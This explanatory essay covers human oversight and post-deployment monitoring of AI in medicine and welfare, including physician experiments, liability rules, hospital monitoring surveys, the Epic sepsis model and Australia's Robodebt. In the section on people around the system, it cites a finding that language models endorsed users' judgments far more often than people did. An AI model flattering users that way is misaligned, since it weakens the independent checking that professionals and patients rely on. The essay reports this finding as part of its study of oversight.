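In one experiment, 248 German physicians rated how reasonable a doctor's choice of dose was. Whichever dose the doctor gave, the rating was about 0.4 points higher when the AI had recommended it. The physicians rated a doctor who rejected the AI's advice to give the standard dose as less reasonable (5.31) than one who accepted it (6.03). Rejecting such advice was the legally riskiest choice in this experiment, whereas some legal scholars had feared that malpractice law would discourage doctors from following unusual AI advice. The experiment used a single written case with no lawyers or opposing experts, so the size of the effect in a real trial is uncertain.

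### Does responsibility make people more careful?

Defenders of a strict duty on the reviewer can accept all this and reply that people who expect blame will check more carefully. Early research gave them some support. In a study published in 2000, the psychologist Linda Skitka and colleagues had students monitor a simulated flight with an automated aid that sometimes failed. Students held accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer automation errors than the others. An earlier simulator study by the same group found that telling professional pilots they were accountable had no such benefit, although pilots who already felt accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors. Telling professionals they are accountable may add little if they already take that responsibility for granted.

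*Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis* (Liu and Wu, July 2026) reports an experiment with 96 licensed physicians in China, randomly assigned to four groups of 24. Each physician diagnosed ten written cases, saw advice from ChatGPT, and could revise any diagnosis that differed from it. Three of the groups first read a statement about how responsibility was divided between the physician and the AI's developers, and saw prompts about it as they worked.

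| Group | Final diagnoses correct |
|---|---|
| No statement | 59% |
| Physician fully responsible | 60% |
| Responsibility shared equally | 50% |
| "Dynamic" responsibility | 72% |

Full responsibility made almost no difference. Equal sharing may have reduced accuracy, but the fall was not statistically significant (p = 0.07). The confidence of physicians in that group matched their accuracy significantly less well. The dynamic group scored 12.5 points higher than the group with no statement (95 per cent interval 4.3 to 20.7), or roughly one extra correct diagnosis per physician.

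Liu and Wu use "dynamic" to mean that reminders of accountability appear when the physician and the AI disagree, not that legal liability moved back and forth. The reminders may have worked simply because they made physicians look again at the right moment, rather than because physicians felt more responsible. Liu and Wu did not measure how responsible anyone felt, and they suggest that a prompt at the moment of conflict may support checking better than a statement beforehand. To separate the two explanations, researchers could show another group a prompt at the same moment that reads only "Your diagnosis differs from the AI's. Check the findings again."

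The result is also weak evidence about the catch rate, because the researchers did not plant errors. The dynamic group may have done better partly by accepting more good advice, since its members revised their diagnoses more often than those in the group with no statement. A prompt triggered by disagreement cannot help when the physician and the AI make the same mistake. No physician faced a patient, a hearing or a lawsuit, so the experiment is better evidence against relying on a written statement of responsibility than against real accountability.

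### Liability for whoever could have prevented the error

If blame does not reliably make reviewers better, it makes more sense to put liability where it will change something. Htin draws on the legal scholar Guido Calabresi's principle of the "cheapest cost avoider", under which the party that could have prevented the harm at the lowest cost should pay for it. Suppose 50 hospitals each use a tool on 10,000 scans a year, and it regularly mistakes one kind of cyst for a tumour. If doctors had to spend two extra minutes on every scan to guard against this, it would take nearly 17,000 hours a year. The provider might correct the model once in 500 hours. (These figures are invented.)

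The answer changes with the error. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* proposes a division of duties that fits the thyroid example well:

| What went wrong | Who could have prevented it most cheaply |
|---|---|
| The tool misreads a common kind of cyst everywhere | The provider, by testing and correcting the model |
| It works elsewhere but fails on one hospital's scanners | The hospital, by testing it on past scans |
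| Doctors have ten seconds to check each flag | The hospital, by allowing more time |
| The doctor ignores an earlier biopsy result in the file | The doctor, by reading the file |

If the doctor paid in all four cases, the provider and the hospital would have little reason to fix the first three. If the provider always paid, the hospital would have less reason to test the tool and the doctor would have less reason to read the file. Htin also worries that strict liability could discourage innovation and stifle open-source software, although the EU's directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity.

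Htin would keep negligence as the main rule but presume that a developer was negligent when its AI causes harm nobody can explain. The developer could rebut this by showing that it had followed a recognised standard for managing risk. Patients would not have to explain how a model works, but the rule could also protect a developer that documented every step of a standard and still sold a tool that misreads cysts. Human review has a similar weakness, because a doctor can sign every flag without looking at the scan.

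Dividing liability this way makes claiming harder for a patient who doesn't know which of the four things went wrong. Courts can avoid this problem by letting the patient claim the whole loss from any liable party, which then recovers a share from the others. The EU's directive does this for manufacturers, importers and other suppliers, but not for a hospital that merely uses a tool it bought. A patient who suspects that the ten-second limit, rather than the software, caused the error must still prove that the hospital was negligent, and will need its records of how long doctors had for each scan.

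## Do organisations watch their AI systems after installing them?

A doctor who carefully checks every output of an AI tool can still fail to notice that the tool is getting worse. Suppose, using invented figures, that a tool that looks for bleeding on head scans used to miss 5 per cent of bleeds and now misses 8 per cent, perhaps because the hospital has bought new scanners. If a doctor sees ten patients with bleeds, the chance that the tool misses none of them falls from 60 to 43 per cent. At either rate, the doctor would not be surprised if the tool missed some bleeds or none, and may never hear about some of the misses.

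The change would be obvious across a group of hospitals with 2,000 bleeds, where the tool's misses would rise from about 100 to about 160, far more than chance could explain. But a doctor who sees ten patients with a bleed a year would need 38 years to collect the roughly 380 results that give an 80 per cent chance of detecting the change, with a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm.

Bias against a group can stay hidden in the same way. *Beyond the algorithm* (Agyei, 2026) discusses a tool that helped US health systems choose patients for extra care. It used predicted costs as a stand-in for medical need, although hospitals had spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients. No single score looked wrong, but when Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues compared thousands of patients in 2019, they found that Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. They estimated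 that removing the disparity would raise the Black share of patients selected for extra help from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

Monitoring only a system's overall accuracy is not enough either. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* warns that a system may remain accurate overall while getting worse in one hospital, on one generation of equipment or for one group of patients. If a tool's miss rate rises from 5 to 20 per cent for a tenth of patients and stays the same for everyone else, its overall miss rate rises only to 6.5 per cent.

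Price argues that oversight of medical AI relies too much on clinicians reviewing each recommendation, according to The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026). The arithmetic supports this, because a change that shows up only in totals across many cases cannot be found by reviewing single cases, however carefully. But those totals come too late to help the current patient, so they cannot replace review of each case.

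### How often hospitals look

A study of 2,425 US hospitals, published in *Health Affairs* and summarised by the University of Minnesota, found that about 65 per cent used predictive models in 2023. Of those, 61 per cent had tested their models' accuracy on their own data and 44 per cent had tested for bias. Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias* adds that local testing was more common among hospitals that used models to predict inpatients' risks than among those that used them for purposes such as outpatient follow-up.

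In the American Hospital Association's 2024 survey, 58 per cent of hospitals with predictive AI said they evaluated or monitored all or most of their models after installation, and another 20 per cent said they did so for some. A further 18 per cent did not know. These answers usually come from one senior person in the hospital's IT department, and "evaluated or monitored" could mean a weekly count of missed cases or a single test two years earlier.

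More detailed studies are less encouraging. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Research Reveals Gaps in Oversight of Artificial Intelligence for Radiology* (2025) reports that in 2022 about a quarter of US hospitals were using AI imaging tools cleared by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), with little comprehensive piloting or monitoring. In Britain, *Translating Real-World Safety and Implementation Gaps* looks back at two AI deployments in the National Health Service. When the tools went live, the paperwork on procurement and data protection was relatively complete, but the plans for monitoring the tools and deciding when to stop using them were less complete.

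*AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, 2026) describes a review, which it does not name, of 12 studies of clinical AI deployments. Nearly all the projects had involved doctors in development and testing, but none reported a formal way for clinicians to keep overseeing the tool afterwards. Yesil concludes that oversight ends once the software goes live. That goes too far, because a hospital may monitor a tool without describing this in a research paper. Even so, the omission from all 12 studies suggests that researchers do not regard monitoring as an essential part of a deployment.

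Hospitals cannot assume that a regulator has checked whether a tool helps patients. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched trial registries and journals for every AI device that the FDA had cleared by December 2025. Only 34 of the 1,357 devices had a registered prospective trial, and researchers had evaluated three on outcomes such as deaths or readmissions.

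### Why organisations find monitoring hard

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, held three workshops in 2025 with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) combines what participants said with a review of 87 papers.

Participants' most basic complaint was a lack of standards. One said, "It's often unclear what exactly to monitor and how." Another did not know what an organisation should do after finding an anomaly. Monitoring also costs money and needs staff who are hard to hire, and competition pushes companies to release products quickly. A supplier may add features to a tool before its customers have worked out how to monitor them.

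The information is also split between the provider and the deployer. A provider often doesn't know how its model performs in use unless the deployer checks and reports back, and the deployer can see little of how the model works. Activity logs might help both, but they may contain personal data that nobody can lawfully share without consent. Some employees also use AI through personal accounts, which their employer cannot see.

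Rao and colleagues collected opinions, so their work does not show how common each barrier is, and it mainly concerns generative AI such as chatbots. Some of the barriers are a poor excuse for not monitoring simpler tools. For example, a hospital that knows which patients had a brain bleed can count how many the software missed without waiting for a national standard.

### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which the organs begin to fail, and early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems built a model into its electronic health record software to score hospital patients' risk of developing sepsis. More than half of US hospitals came to use it, according to Michigan Medicine's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*.

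Epic's fact sheet gave its sepsis model a score of 76 to 83 per cent. The score is how often a model assigns a higher risk to a patient who develops sepsis than to one who does not, so guessing would score 50. In June 2021, Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published an outside test covering 38,455 hospital stays, as HealthDay's *Clinical Benefit of Epic Sepsis Model in Question* (2021) reported. The model scored 63 per cent, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds*. The researchers excluded risk scores produced after a clinician had intervened, because a warning is no use by then.

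At the alert setting Wong and colleagues tested, the model missed 1,709 of 2,552 patients with sepsis, or 67 per cent. It still flagged 18 per cent of all hospital stays, and only about one flagged patient in eight had sepsis. Doctors on the wards would have noticed the false alarms more easily than the missed cases, which Wong and colleagues found in records the hospital already held.

The model's performance also varied between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that other outside tests of the first version gave scores from 47 to 83 per cent, so it did as well as Epic claimed in some places and no better than guessing in others. A later study of more than 800,000 patient encounters at nine hospitals helped to explain why. University of Michigan IHPI's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital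 factors* reports that the model did worse where there were more cases of sepsis, more patients with several illnesses and more cancer patients. Finding this pattern required comparing data from different hospitals.

Epic started work on a new version in February 2021, four months before Wong's paper appeared, and released it in the second half of 2022. The first version used the same fixed formula everywhere. The second learns from each hospital's data and uses a standard international definition of sepsis, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*. When another study found that the model's alerts came late, Epic told Becker's Hospital Review that each organisation chooses the score that triggers an alert. This is a fair point, so a hospital that never checks its setting shares responsibility for the result.

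The new version is better. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, published in 2026, covers 227,091 hospital stays in four US health systems and reports scores of 82 to 92 per cent. But performance still varied widely between institutions, and staff faced many false alarms. Even a model that ranks patients well can produce many false alarms, because most patients never develop sepsis.

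*A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* found that several of Epic's other tools also scored lower in outside tests than in Epic's own. An Epic spokesperson told the journalist Anuja Vaidya that these tests mostly covered first-generation models, and that Epic already advises customers to validate tools locally. The company and its critics therefore agree that each hospital should run its own tests. In the 2023 survey, about four in ten hospitals with predictive models did not report testing the models' accuracy.

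### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which checked welfare claimants' reported income against tax records, used simple automation rather than modern AI. Unlike the missed sepsis cases, its errors were obvious to many people, who reported them for years.

Welfare recipients told the government their earnings every fortnight, while the tax office held a figure for the whole year. From 2015, the scheme spread the yearly figure evenly over 26 fortnights and treated any difference from what the person had reported as a possible debt. A student might earn A$13,000 in six months of work, then have no income and claim benefits for the next six. Averaging would assign A$500 to every fortnight, including the 13 in which the student correctly reported no income. The student would then have to disprove the debt, perhaps with payslips from years earlier. Officials had previously investigated about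 20,000 discrepancies a year, but by late 2016 the scheme was sending about 20,000 letters a week.

The royal commission into Robodebt, which reported in July 2023, found that the warnings began before the launch. Lawyers at the Department of Social Services had advised in 2014 that averaging income in this way did not fit the law, but the proposal that ministers approved the next year said that no change in the law was needed. In 2017 Colleen Taylor, an officer who worked on these debts, wrote to the head of the department running the scheme with examples of errors, but senior officials continued the scheme after hearing these concerns.

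People outside the department had no more success. Volunteers collected recipients' stories on a website called #NotMyDebt. In March 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard welfare appeals, ruled that an average could not prove a debt. The government kept averaging and did not appeal, though an appeal would have brought the question before a higher body. The tribunal did not publish such rulings, so other recipients with the same kind of debt had no way to learn of them. In 2019 Madeleine Masterton challenged a debt in the Federal Court, and the department recalculated it as zero before a judge could decide whether the method was lawful.

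The government conceded the point in another recipient's case in November 2019. By then it had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.7 billion from about 433,000 people. The commission called the scheme "neither fair nor legal". It heard from two mothers whose sons had killed themselves while facing these debts.

### The people around the system

Isabella Banks (2026), in *Humans-around-the-loop*, argues that good oversight depends more on how the people around an AI system deal with one another than on how one person interacts with it. Professionals learn to judge difficult cases partly by consulting colleagues, and Banks fears that they will be discouraged from asking when an AI system's answers seem certain. Banks cites a study in which leading language models endorsed their users' judgments 49 per cent more often than people did. Professionals also need contact with the people their decisions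 affect, and with developers, so that they can help choose the data and design the monitoring.

Robodebt fits this argument well, since lawyers, staff, recipients and a tribunal member each knew something that should have stopped the scheme. It also suggests that the argument has a limit. Taylor reached the head of the department, but this achieved nothing because the people who listened did not have to act. Better relationships would help an organisation learn about errors sooner, but it also needs rules about how to respond to them.

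### What monitoring needs

A hospital has to find out what happened to its patients, including those the tool did not flag. For a tool that looks for brain bleeds, this could mean having a radiologist read a random sample of unflagged scans without the AI, and sorting the results by patient group, site and scanner. Outcomes alone can mislead. If doctors treat a flagged patient early and sepsis never develops, the record looks the same as a false alarm. The hospital should therefore also track how many alerts staff receive and how often they override them. (Planted errors can measure whether the reviewers are still catching mistakes.)

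Somebody must be responsible for these figures. In the 2024 hospital survey, 74 per cent of hospitals with predictive AI said that several bodies were accountable for evaluating it. Sharing the work may be useful, but each body can assume that another is doing it. Agyei uses the term "accountability vacuum" for duties that nobody has clearly assigned or carried out, even where the law applies. Putting one person in charge is not enough either. Becker's Hospital Review's *Academic medical centers grapple with AI governance* describes hospitals where one person decides which models to use, without consistent requirements to evaluate them.

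Staff need a place to report errors, and someone has to compare the reports. If 50 hospitals each see one strange miss, only the provider or someone using a shared database can recognise a pattern. Rao and colleagues note that existing databases of AI incidents use different criteria, and a workshop participant complained that they depend heavily on news coverage. News outlets will seldom report a missed bleed in an ordinary hospital.

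Appeals from the people affected can expose errors that staff never see, such as a wrong debt or the unfair rejection of a job applicant. They work as monitoring only if the organisation checks whether the same error affected other people. After Carney's ruling, the Australian government could have searched for and suspended every debt based on the same averaging. Because few people appeal, a low number of complaints is not evidence that a system works.

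Finally, someone must be able to switch the system off or go back to an earlier version, as *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* recommends. As with the tests of reviewers, the organisation should decide in advance how many errors would trigger this. In the head-scan example, a hospital group that expects the tool to miss 5 per cent of bleeds could suspend it if it misses 28 or more of the next 400. This would happen about 5 per cent of the time if the tool is still as good as before, and about 80 per cent of the time if its miss rate has risen to 8 per cent. The person who applies the limit should not work for the department that relies on the tool's savings. The Australian government had already counted Robodebt's expected savings in its budget, so stopping the scheme meant finding the money elsewhere.
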